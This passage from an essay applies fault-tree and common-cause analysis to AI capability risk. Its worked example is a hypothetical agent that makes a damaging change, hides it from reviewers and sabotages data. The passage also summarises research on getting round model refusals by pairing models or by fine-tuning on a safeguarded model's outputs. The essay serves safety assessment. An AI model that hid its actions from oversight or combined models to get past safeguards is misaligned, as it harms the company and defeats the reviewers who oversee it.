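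In the agent example, a company that prevents only L is exposed if its tests of L were wrong. Level 2 prevention reduces this risk by blocking two events in each cut set. The company can prevent both W and L, or it can prevent one of them together with R and either K or H. The first option needs only two measures, but an agent that can neither plan nor write to the system may not be of much use.

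Blanchard, Youngblood and Diaconesea (2024), in *Multiattribute Risk Analysis Techniques in a Cyber Security Application*, applied the procedure to a fictional reactor modelled on several real ones, to find which circuit breakers the operator should protect from hackers. The model had 451 events in which an attack puts a breaker in the wrong position. They treated all of these events as certain, since the probability of a deliberate attack is hard to estimate, and this produced 7.5 million minimal cut sets. Protecting against 149 of the 451 events was enough to ensure that every set had at least two events that were either blocked attacks or ordinary equipment failures that were already unlikely.

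The team also looked for breakers they could protect to keep the plant generating electricity. For this goal, they had to settle for blocking one event per cut set instead of two, because some of the systems involved had single points of failure, each of which forms a cut set with only one event.

A cut set can also be blocked without preventing any of its events. Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024) note in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* that a combination is impossible if two of its events can never occur together, even when each is common by itself. The company might let some accounts go without review and give others write access, but never allow both for the same account. W and R would each still occur, but {W, L, R} would not. This rule blocks only that cut set, but with {W, L, R} gone, K and H become necessary alongside W and L, so the agent would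 now be safe if it could not hide a change.

### Contributing causes and bottlenecks

Some events, such as H, are easy to mistake for necessary ones. An agent that can't hide its changes can still do the damage through {W, L, R}. But suppose an agent does the damage through {W, L, K, H}, on an account that reviewers check. An investigator would correctly report that somebody would have stopped the agent if it had been unable to hide the change.

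The philosopher J. L. Mackie described such causes in 1965. When people say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they mean that it was an essential part of one combination of conditions that was enough to start the fire. The short circuit was not enough by itself, since something flammable also had to be nearby, and it was not indispensable, since an overturned stove could have started a fire too. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. "Necessary" here means necessary only within that combination. In a fault tree, such combinations are minimal cut sets, and H is an INUS condition because it belongs to {W, L, K, H}.

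L also fits Mackie's definition, so evidence that a capability was essential in one incident or attack scenario does not show whether the capability is like L or like H. That requires checking the other cut sets.

An event can appear in more cut sets than any other and still contribute little to the risk. Vesely and colleagues give an example in which a pump fills a tank, and a pressure switch should stop the pump before the tank bursts. The tree has five minimal cut sets, and the switch is in three of them, more than any other component. But those three account for less than 0.1 percent of the probability that the tank bursts. A relay whose failure alone can keep the pump running accounts for 86 percent. They add that the most common mistake students make in this exercise is to jump straight from the burst tank to the switch, which makes them miss the relay. The switch is then in every remaining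 cut set that involves the pump, so a student may well conclude that a perfect switch would prevent the pump from bursting the tank.

A bottleneck whose absence only slows the process down is a necessary event only if the top event has a deadline that the slower process would miss. The pump in this example takes 60 seconds to pressurize the tank. At half speed it would take about two minutes, and the tank would still burst if nothing stopped the process. Full speed is therefore not necessary for "the tank bursts", though it may be for "the tank bursts within 90 seconds". Likewise, a missing skill might stretch an attacker's work from a week to a year. If the top event has a deadline of a month, the skill is necessary, and the cap on the probability is valid for that month but does not cover the following year. The delay can be very valuable if defenders use it, but an argument that relies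 on it needs a stated deadline.

### Importance measures

Engineers also rank events by importance, and people can easily mistake a highly ranked event for a necessary one. Rausand writes in *System Reliability Theory* that importance measures are meant to rank components only coarsely by their influence on the system. Three of these measures rank the events in the agent example differently.

*Structural importance* depends only on the logic of the tree. *STK3405*, a University of Oslo course in reliability analysis, defines it as the fraction of all states of the other components in which the component is critical, meaning that it decides the outcome. In the agent example, the other four events have 16 possible combinations. L is critical in five of them and H in only one.

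*Birnbaum importance* takes the probabilities into account. It is P(T) when the event is certain minus P(T) when the event is impossible. For R, that is 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095.

*Fussell-Vesely importance* is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by P(T). For H, that is 0.005 / 0.00975, or about 0.51.

| Event | P(T) if the event is impossible | Structural | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely |
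|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 5/16 | 0.0195 | 1 |
| L | 0 | 5/16 | 0.0488 | 1 |
| K | 0.005 | 1/16 | 0.0095 | 0.51 |
| H | 0.005 | 1/16 | 0.0475 | 0.51 |
| R | 0.005 | 3/16 | 0.0950 | 0.51 |

Birnbaum importance ranks R first, although R is not necessary for T, and ranks W, which is necessary, fourth. R ranks high mainly because P(T) would rise so much if reviewers skipped every account. This is useful, but it does not show whether preventing R would be enough to prevent T.

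A necessary event always has the highest structural importance, or ties for highest with other necessary events. But the highest-ranked event may not be necessary, because some event must rank highest even in a tree with no necessary events.

Fussell-Vesely importance comes closest to a test of whether an event is necessary. It equals 1 for every necessary event, because every cut set contains that event. If the list of cut sets is complete and every combination of events has some chance of occurring, it equals 1 only for necessary events. But a value just below 1 can be misleading. Suppose the company's reviewers hardly ever skip an account, so that R has a probability of 0.0001. The Fussell-Vesely importance of H rises to 0.998, and an agent without H has only a one in 100,000 chance of doing the damage, which for many purposes is as good as zero. If the company later cuts its review staff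 and R rises to 0.5, the same agent does the damage with a probability of 0.05. An agent without L still could not do it. The absence of a necessary event prevents the damage even if other events in the tree become more likely, but a high importance score does not guarantee this.

In *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, Blanchard and Youngblood compared importance scores with prevention sets for the equipment inside a reactor's containment building. An accident can fill the building with hot steam, which may disable many components at once, so they asked which of about fifty groups of components the operator should make sure could withstand it. They first chose the 13 groups whose Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.5 percent, a common industry threshold, and recalculated the risk assuming that these groups would survive and all the others would fail. The frequency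 of core damage was several times that of the original model, in which the steam disabled nothing. When they instead assumed that 17 groups taken from a prevention set would survive, the frequency was within 10 percent of the original.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the importance scores, because they selected 13 groups and the prevention set contained 17. Blanchard and Youngblood acknowledge that a lower threshold would have selected more. But each score covers only one group, and a plant's safety functions need several components to work together. Protecting a valve achieves little if the instrument that triggers it fails in the steam. A prevention set consists of complete combinations of equipment that keep the reactor safe if they work. The procedure found more than 180,000 such sets for this plant, each with over 400 basic events, and Blanchard and Youngblood tested the one that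 required protecting the fewest components from steam.

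## What it means for a capability to be absent

L, the ability to carry out a long plan, is in both minimal cut sets of the agent example, so an agent without it cannot do the damage. The company still has to show that its agent lacks L, the fourth premise of the argument. A planning test produces a score, which the company has to turn into a yes or a no.

### Turning a score into an event

Suppose the shortest plan that does the damage has 12 steps. If the company defines L as "the agent can complete a plan of 20 steps", an agent that manages 15 lacks L and can still do the damage. L is then no longer a necessary event, although the diagram has not changed. If the threshold is five steps, L is necessary, because any agent that can complete 12 steps can complete five. But an agent that manages eight steps has L, so the company cannot use the argument to clear it, even though it cannot do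 the damage. Any threshold up to 12 keeps the argument valid, but a lower threshold lets the company clear fewer agents. The company will rarely know the length of the shortest plan, which is a good reason to set the threshold low.

The definition also has to cover agents that succeed occasionally by luck. An agent that completes the 12 steps in only 2 percent of its attempts will fail all of 20 test runs about two times in three. If it then makes 100 independent attempts after deployment, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent, unless an early failure leads to its detection. That chance falls below 1 percent only if the success rate is below about one in 10,000, and confirming such a low rate with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 30,000 test runs without a success. It is more practical to show that the agent fails at something much easier than the harmful task.

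Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds in terms close to those of a fault tree. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and defines a Critical Capability Level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to do so. The April 2026 version adds lower Tracked Capability Levels for harms that are significant but not severe, because a threshold that is low enough for one top event can be too high for another. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of these levels, because such a model should lack the capabilities that the harms require.

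For some harms there may be no sharp threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk in nine cyberattack scenarios. In seven of them, the estimate was higher when attackers used the best AI then available than when they used little or none, and significantly higher again for a hypothetical AI that reliably performs every benchmark task. The increase came from all four factors in the models: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. A threshold for whether an AI system can carry out an attack would not account for the first two, since a system well below it may still help more people try more often.

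These numbers are expert judgements, not counts of real attacks. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how each factor changes with benchmark scores, and a simulation combines their estimates. Still, a gradual rise is plausible even if each attack has a sharp threshold, because the threshold varies from attack to attack.

If some risk remains below the threshold, the cap on the probability needs a second term:

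P(T) ≤ P(L) + P(T given not L)

The strict argument assumes that an agent without L has no chance of doing the damage. If the chance that an agent has L is 0.01, and an agent without L has a 0.005 chance of doing the damage anyway, the total chance of damage is at most 0.015. This bound is still useful, but the company now has to estimate the chance of damage without L, and testing for L does not provide that estimate.

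A safety margin covers part of the uncertainty. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models asks developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached (*Safety & Security Chapter*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute). They must leave a margin for later improvements in capability, for tests that understate what the model can do, and for safeguards that people get around. The code is a voluntary way to comply with EU rules that became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

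### Whose capability it is

An agent that loses track after four steps can work through all 12 if a simple program keeps the list and restarts the agent for each item. An employee could do the program's job by reading out each step. In both cases the model fails the test for L, but the company's system as a whole can carry out a long plan.

Knowledge is even easier to supply from outside. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues with a language model that lacked knowledge of biological threats. The model could still answer questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answer, such as a scientific paper. Lacking the knowledge may still limit a model, because human experts search the web for answers in their field more effectively than other people do, and the same may be true of models. Apparently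 nobody has tested this directly on large models.

Another model can also supply what the first one lacks. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that complied but often did the work badly. They divided tasks between the two and compared the results with those of each model working alone, including when a single model handled all the parts. That last comparison separates the effect of combining models from the effect of dividing the task.

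| Task | Best result from either model alone | Result from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Program code with a deliberate security flaw | 3% | 43% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 2% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | 11% | 22% |

The pairs in the table are among the most successful. Another weak model wrote flawed code in 25 percent of cases by itself and in only 31 percent with its best partner. GPT-4 graded the code and the scripts, and another language model had written the tasks, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves, without knowing which system had made them. The models are now old, but success generally rose when either partner was stronger.

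The algebra shows why separate tests missed this. Let A₁ and A₂ mean that the first or second model is able to do the harmful task, and C₁ and C₂ that it complies with the request. Testing each model by itself examines

T = A₁·C₁ + A₂·C₂

The first model refuses and the second is unable, so both terms are false. But if the task can be split so that ability comes from one model and compliance from the other, a person with access to both faces a different expression:

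T = (A₁ + A₂)·(C₁ + C₂) = A₁·C₁ + A₁·C₂ + A₂·C₁ + A₂·C₂

The term A₁·C₂ is true. Ten models give ten terms for single models and 90 for mixed pairs, so testing each model on its own covers a tenth of the terms.

Later work suggests that the help a weaker model gets from a stronger one can outlast a single task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, report that an open model fine-tuned on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40 percent of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between it and an unrestricted frontier model. Open models are also improving relative to closed ones. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts models with freely downloadable weights less than a year behind the leading closed models and describes the gap as shrinking.

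To repair the argument, the company can define L over the whole deployed system. L then stops being a basic event and becomes an OR gate:

L = model can plan + software can plan for it + another model can + a person can

L is absent only if every input is absent. Jackson and colleagues take this approach and assess the AI system with its tools, surrounding software and interfaces instead of the model alone. Google likewise tries to test its models with the kind of software and computing power people will probably use with them.

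The repair works best for a company that controls its agent's surroundings. It can list the tools the agent may call and the employees who work with it, then test the agent together with them. The developer of a public model can't make such a list, because users can bring in any other model, document or colleague. A developer who claims that the model lacks B therefore has to say which outside help the claim allows for.

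### When the lack of a capability causes the harm

Even a real and complete absence is reassuring only if the fault tree is coherent, and a tree with NOT gates may not be. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) gives the example of a pump whose failure prevents an explosion by cutting off fuel to a failing engine, so repairing the pump would make the explosion possible.

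A NOT gate is only a rough sign that a tree is non-coherent, as Jahanian notes. The expression X + (NOT X)·Y contains a NOT gate but is coherent, because it simplifies to X + Y. A gate that passes when exactly one of two inputs occurs can make a tree non-coherent even if the diagram has no NOT gate.

With an AI agent, the missing event can be a capability. Suppose the company keeps its live data next to a copy for testing, and the top event T is that the agent destroys the live data. There are three basic events:

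- U: the agent can tell the live data from the test copy.
- M: it is out to do damage.
- J: its job includes deleting test data.

An agent that is out to do damage has to find the right target, so the deliberate route needs U and M. The accidental route needs J and the absence of U, because the agent then deletes the live data in the belief that it is tidying up. For simplicity, assume that an agent without U always confuses the two:

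T = U·M + (NOT U)·J

An analyst who considered only sabotage would draw only the first branch, conclude that U is necessary and recommend an agent without it. Suppose that M has a probability of 0.01 and J of 0.2, independently of U. P(T) is then 0.01 with U and 0.2 without it, so removing U makes the loss of the data twenty times as likely. Removing U lowers the probability only if malice is more likely than the clean-up job.

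The quick check for necessary events also fails here. To test M, the analyst assumes that M is absent and that U and J occur. The first branch is false because M is absent, and the second is false because U is present, so T does not occur and M looks necessary. But an agent with no bad intentions can still destroy the data if it lacks U. In a non-coherent tree, the analyst has to run the check with each event whose absence can contribute to T both present and absent.

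*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into a procedure for assessing AI systems. It divides hazards into two kinds. In a competence-based hazard, the system succeeds at something people don't want, like the saboteur in the first branch. In an incompetence-based hazard, the system seems to try to do what people want but fails, like the agent that tidies up the wrong data. The two can also combine. A system that plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plans may carry out an unsafe plan competently.

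Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms and consider them harder to predict, because accuracy scores and similar tests mainly measure failures. If they are right, removing U could still be worthwhile. With the probabilities above, removing U reduces the expected loss if sabotage does more than twenty times as much damage as an accident, perhaps because a saboteur would destroy the backups too.

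In the "bottleneck analysis" of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors examine one feature of a system at a time, such as a capability, a field of knowledge or a form of access. They raise it to the highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and ask which new harms become possible. This is well suited to finding the first branch of the tree. To find the second, assessors must lower the capability and ask what goes wrong, which they do in the separate analysis of competence and incompetence. They also examine features in pairs. There are too many larger combinations to go through one by one, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from catalogues of known and imagined threats.

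The simplest repair is to split the top event. "The agent destroys the live data on purpose" is U·M, a coherent tree in which U is necessary, so an inability argument can cover it. "The agent destroys the live data by mistake" needs its own tree. Renaming NOT U, for example as V for "the agent confuses the two", removes the NOT gate from the diagram, but the company still can't prevent U without causing V.

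### Order and time

An ordinary fault tree also ignores the order of events. The set {W, L, K, H} counts as complete whether the agent learns how the reviewers work before it makes its change or after they have caught it. Dugan and colleagues invented dynamic fault trees in the early 1990s to overcome such limits, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). Their priority-AND gate passes only if its inputs occur in a fixed order, and once they have occurred in any other order it can never pass, as *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) explains. If every order is equally likely, a priority-AND gate with two inputs passes half as often as an ordinary AND gate, and one with three inputs passes a sixth as often.

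A single-capability bound is still valid if the fault tree ignores the order of events. A priority-AND gate, which requires its inputs to occur in a set order, passes only when an ordinary AND gate would also pass. An event that is necessary in the ordinary tree therefore stays necessary when priority-AND gates replace the AND gates.

The company can also impose the order of events. *One Net Fits All* (2018) distinguishes the priority-AND gate, which responds to the order in which events occur, from a sequence enforcer, which allows them to occur in only one order. A system that grants write access only after a person has approved the agent's plan is a sequence enforcer.

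Another dynamic gate represents spare parts. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) points out that ordinary trees cannot faithfully model a backup that stays idle until the main part fails. Outside help for an AI system can work the same way. An agent that plans well has no reason to ask another model for a plan, so the company may see no sign of this route until it removes the agent's planning ability. Tests for L therefore need to include the weakened agent with all its usual tools.

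Capabilities that are never present on the same day can still combine. Suppose that in March the company's agent can read the reviewers' guidelines, so it has K, but it lacks L. In June the company replaces it with a model that has L but cannot open the guidelines. A test in either month would show that {W, L, K, H} is incomplete. But if the first agent left notes on the guidelines in a folder that the second one reads, the second has both K and L. The company has to treat stored notes as part of the system or delete them when it changes the model.

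For the same reason, any claim that a capability is absent needs to state when it would stop holding. The EU code requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of these conditions arises, or if further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do. Serious incidents and better testing methods can also require an update. A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed version. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

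Most of these triggers concern the developer's own model. Another company's release can also end a capability's absence by adding new mixed pairs to the list. Jones and colleagues advise developers to reassess a deployed model for this reason. The code covers this case only through a general clause about developments that make the assessment materially inaccurate. A specific condition, such as the release of a stronger model with downloadable weights, would be easier to apply.

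A later expiry date requires a larger safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn its staff if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company in the example can calculate a similar threshold. Suppose that every four months, better tools and software double the length of the plans its agent can complete, and that the company tests the agent every six months. The length then grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. If the damage takes 12 steps, the agent must not manage more than four at the time of a test, because four steps would become about 11 by the next one. If the company tested only once a year, the length would grow eightfold between tests, and even an agent that managed two steps would be too capable.

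## Common-cause failure

The upgrade that doubles the length of an agent's plans may also make it better at hiding its changes. The calculations for the company's agent have so far treated L, the ability to carry out a long plan, and H, the ability to hide a change from a reviewer, as independent. If one upgrade brings both, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that the agent has both. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate items fail. In reactors and aircraft, it has disabled safeguards that their designers expected to fail one at a time.

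### One event in place of two

Suppose an accident happens only if two barriers fail. A is the failure of the first barrier and B the failure of the second, so {A, B} is a minimal cut set. Each barrier can break down for reasons of its own, A₁ and B₁, and both stop working if the power goes off, which is X. In algebra, A = A₁ + X and B = B₁ + X. Therefore

A·B = (A₁ + X)·(B₁ + X)

A·B = A₁·B₁ + A₁·X + B₁·X + X·X (distribution)

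A·B = A₁·B₁ + A₁·X + B₁·X + X (X·X = X)

A·B = A₁·B₁ + X (absorption, used twice)

The accident now has two minimal cut sets, {A₁, B₁} and {X}. The power cut, X, is a single point of failure that does not appear in a diagram that stops at A and B. Adding a third barrier on the same power supply would turn {A₁, B₁} into {A₁, B₁, C₁} but leave {X} unchanged.

Youngblood and colleagues apply this algebra to a cut set in which five more things must go wrong after an initial fault. If X can cause all five, the accident needs only X. Besides shared power, their examples of X include a harsh environment and a design error that makes similar parts wear out in the same way. They describe much of risk analysis as a search for such shared causes.

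Nuclear engineers did not always search for common-cause failures. The older approach to reactor safety assumed that special requirements for safety equipment ruled them out, according to an American Society of Mechanical Engineers task force whose comparison Youngblood and colleagues reproduce. Many plants of that era have identical sets of backup equipment. This satisfied the rule that a plant must withstand the failure of any single component, but any design error in one set is also present in the others.

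### The beta factor

To put a number on X, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s. Each barrier fails with a total probability Q. A fraction β of that probability comes from a cause that disables all the barriers together, and the rest is separate for each barrier. For two barriers,

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)·Q)² + β·Q

If Q is 0.01 and the barriers are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.0001. If β is 0.1, the probability is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011. That is nearly eleven times as high, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90 percent of it.

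| Number of barriers | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000198 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000100 | 0.00100 |

If all the barriers failed independently, a third one would make the accident a hundred times less likely. With a β of 0.1, it reduces the probability by only about 7 percent, and adding more barriers cannot bring the probability below β·Q, which is 0.001. Keeping just two barriers but reducing β to 0.01, for example by giving each barrier its own power supply, lowers the probability more than fivefold.

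The model is crude because a real shared cause may disable two of three barriers and leave the third working. It also needs a value for β, and any value for AI safeguards is a guess.

### Fire, debris and flood

The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had two divisions of safety equipment so that one could take over if the other failed. On 22 March 1975, a worker's candle ignited the flammable seal around some cables. The fire burned for nearly seven hours, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*. It spread through the room below the control room, which contained cables for both the safety systems and their backups. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016) reports that the fire disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of another. The NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975), a bulletin issued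 two days after the fire, traces it to construction work on a third unit.

Damage to both divisions was "unexpected", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The operators had to lower the pressure in one reactor and cool it with a makeshift arrangement using a pump that was not part of the emergency system. The fire also caused lights on the control panel to give them false readings about the condition of the safety systems.

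The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and it could fly after losing any one of them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying*, the aviation expert John Gallipault said design engineers expected all three to fail about once in 300 years. On 19 July 1989, a large rotating disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst, and the fragments damaged all three hydraulic systems. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, one of them a month later.

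The hydraulic systems worked independently, but there was little room in the tail, and their lines ran close together. *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, by the US aviation regulator (FAA), lists the assumptions that proved wrong, including that the systems were far enough apart to withstand debris from an engine. The manufacturer had assessed the danger, but there was no official guidance or industry standard for doing so at the time. *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), by the US accident investigators (NTSB), found that the debris exceeded the protection the design provided.

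A fourth system might not have helped. The FAA points to a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 that lost all four of its hydraulic systems in 1985, when a bulkhead ruptured and damaged the part of the tail where the four systems came together.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had emergency diesel generators in case the electricity grid failed. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences allowed for flooded most of them, along with equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors melted down. An analyst who multiplied the chance of losing the grid by the chance of losing the generators would have missed that one earthquake could cause both. The surviving generator was on higher ground and cooled by air instead of seawater, and the operators used it to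 keep two other reactors safe.

### Programs written apart

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. Separate teams should make different mistakes, so if one version fails, the others will outvote it. The method relies on independence, as redundant pumps do, although software has no cables or pipes that a fire or flood can reach.

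Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this in a 1984 experiment, published in a journal in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities in Virginia and California each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They did not allow the students to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

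Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99 percent of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but this happened 1,255 times. At least three programs failed together in more than half of those cases, and eight failed together on two inputs.

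Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all 323. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. About half of the faults in the experiment involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students overlooked the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even without talking to each other.

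Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. It is fair to object that the programmers were students, the programs were short, and there was only one problem to solve. The Shape of Code notes that later studies found much lower error rates, which suggests that using students raised the number of faults. But it adds that replications also found correlated mistakes.

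*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The new experiment used the same specification with 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 cases. In a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

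Using different agent systems or programming languages gave little protection against shared failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 81 of the 146 such pairs in different programming languages.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three that voted failed on an average of 131, about two-thirds fewer. The worst group failed on 419, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups of three would have failed on an average of only about 0.3 inputs, less than a thousandth of the single-program average.

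### The calculations that fail

The single-capability bound, P(T) ≤ P(L), does not involve multiplying probabilities, so it holds even when capabilities share a cause. The company only has to make sure that P(L) covers every way the agent might have the capability, including ways that would also give it other capabilities.

Estimates that multiply several unlikely conditions do break. With W (write access) at 0.5, L at 0.2, K (knowledge of the review process) at 0.5, H at 0.1 and R (reviewers skip the account) at 0.05, P(T) was 0.00975 under independence. Suppose instead that agents acquire the three capabilities in a fixed order as they improve: first K, then L, then H. Any agent that can hide its changes then also has K and L, so the probability of all three is 0.1 instead of 0.01. If W and R remain independent of everything else, P(T) becomes

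0.5 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.0525

This is more than five times as high, although no individual probability has changed. The cap of 0.2 from L still holds.

A cut set is never more likely than its rarest event, so an analyst can bound P(T) without knowing how the events are related. The probability is at most 0.1 for {W, L, K, H} and 0.05 for {W, L, R}, so P(T) is at most 0.15. The path set {H, R} gives the same bound. Because this bound allows for any dependence between the events, it is fifteen times the estimate under independence.

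For an OR gate, a shared cause has the opposite effect and lowers the probability of harm. Suppose either of two events is enough for the harm and each has a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.19. If half of each probability comes from a shared cause, the chance is about 0.15, because the events then tend to occur together. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk mainly for combined hazards, whose cut sets contain many events.

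People can also assume independence without explicitly multiplying probabilities. Suppose the company reviews every account, so that R cannot occur and {W, L, K, H} is the only cut set. It then claims that its agent lacks L and that it lacks H. Either claim, if true, would rule out the damage, so the agent can do it only if both are wrong. If each claim has a 0.1 probability of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01. But if half of each claim's error probability comes from a shared cause, the probability that both are wrong is about 0.05 + 0.05², or 0.0525. The second claim then roughly halves the risk instead of reducing it tenfold.

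| Share of each error that has a common cause | Two claims both wrong | Three claims all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A shared cause also changes what the company should do when it discovers a mistake. If the errors are independent, finding that the claim about L is wrong leaves the chance that the claim about H is wrong at 0.1. If half of each claim's chance of error comes from a shared cause, the same finding raises that chance to more than 0.5, and the company would be unwise to keep relying on H while it repairs its test of L.

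Even a company that relies only on L can multiply probabilities without justification when it estimates P(L) from several tests. Suppose that P(L) is 0.2 before testing, that each test misses the capability in a tenth of the agents that have it, and that agents without L always fail. After the agent fails one test, P(L) is about 0.024. A second failure reduces it to 0.0025 if the tests err independently, but to 0.013 if half of their errors have a common cause. The inequality P(T) ≤ P(L) holds in both cases, but a company that wrongly assumes independence would use a value of P(L) that is about five times too low.

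### Whether AI capabilities rise together

Most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, write that this assumption "is rarely justified" because the capabilities of language models tend to rise and fall together. In their example, a language model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping that malware evade detection. Modelling such links takes work because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters.

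AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 configurations of recent AI models (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, ranging from academic knowledge and scientific coding to simulated professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the configurations identically. A single weighted combination of the twelve scores accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores.

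Multiplying the probabilities of two positively correlated skills underestimates how often they occur together. For example, if only the top tenth of models have each skill to a dangerous degree, 1 percent of models would have both if the skills were independent. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.79, about 5.5 percent have both.

More than half of the models that have one of the skills therefore also have the other. Strength in A and C is evidence that a system also has B. The single-capability bound is appealing because it rules out the hazard for any system without B, however good the system is at A and C, but a claim that a strong model lacks B needs better support than the same claim about a weak one.

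Part of the correlation arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu found that release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the share may not have fallen at all. Zhu also cites a study by Ryan Kearns, in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation on another leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48. At 0.48, about 3 percent of models would have both dangerous skills, still three times the figure if the skills were independent.

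A company choosing between models from the same month should make such an adjustment, but a developer who wants to know whether next year's model will gain L and H together should not, because progress over time is the shared cause.

Other studies support the same conclusion, but they add less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its data come from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm whose leaderboard Zhu used. If that firm's methods make scores look more alike than they should, both results are wrong for the same reason.

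Some evidence also suggests that models specialize. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer 2026) found that a single component explained 92 percent of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among models released from September 2024 on, when models specialized in reasoning appeared. The groups contained only eight and four models, so the drop may be due to chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) predicts most benchmark scores well from one number per model, but some models still stand out in particular fields. The paper cites an analysis that found a second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Zhu predicted scores on the professional benchmarks slightly better with several factors than with a single average.

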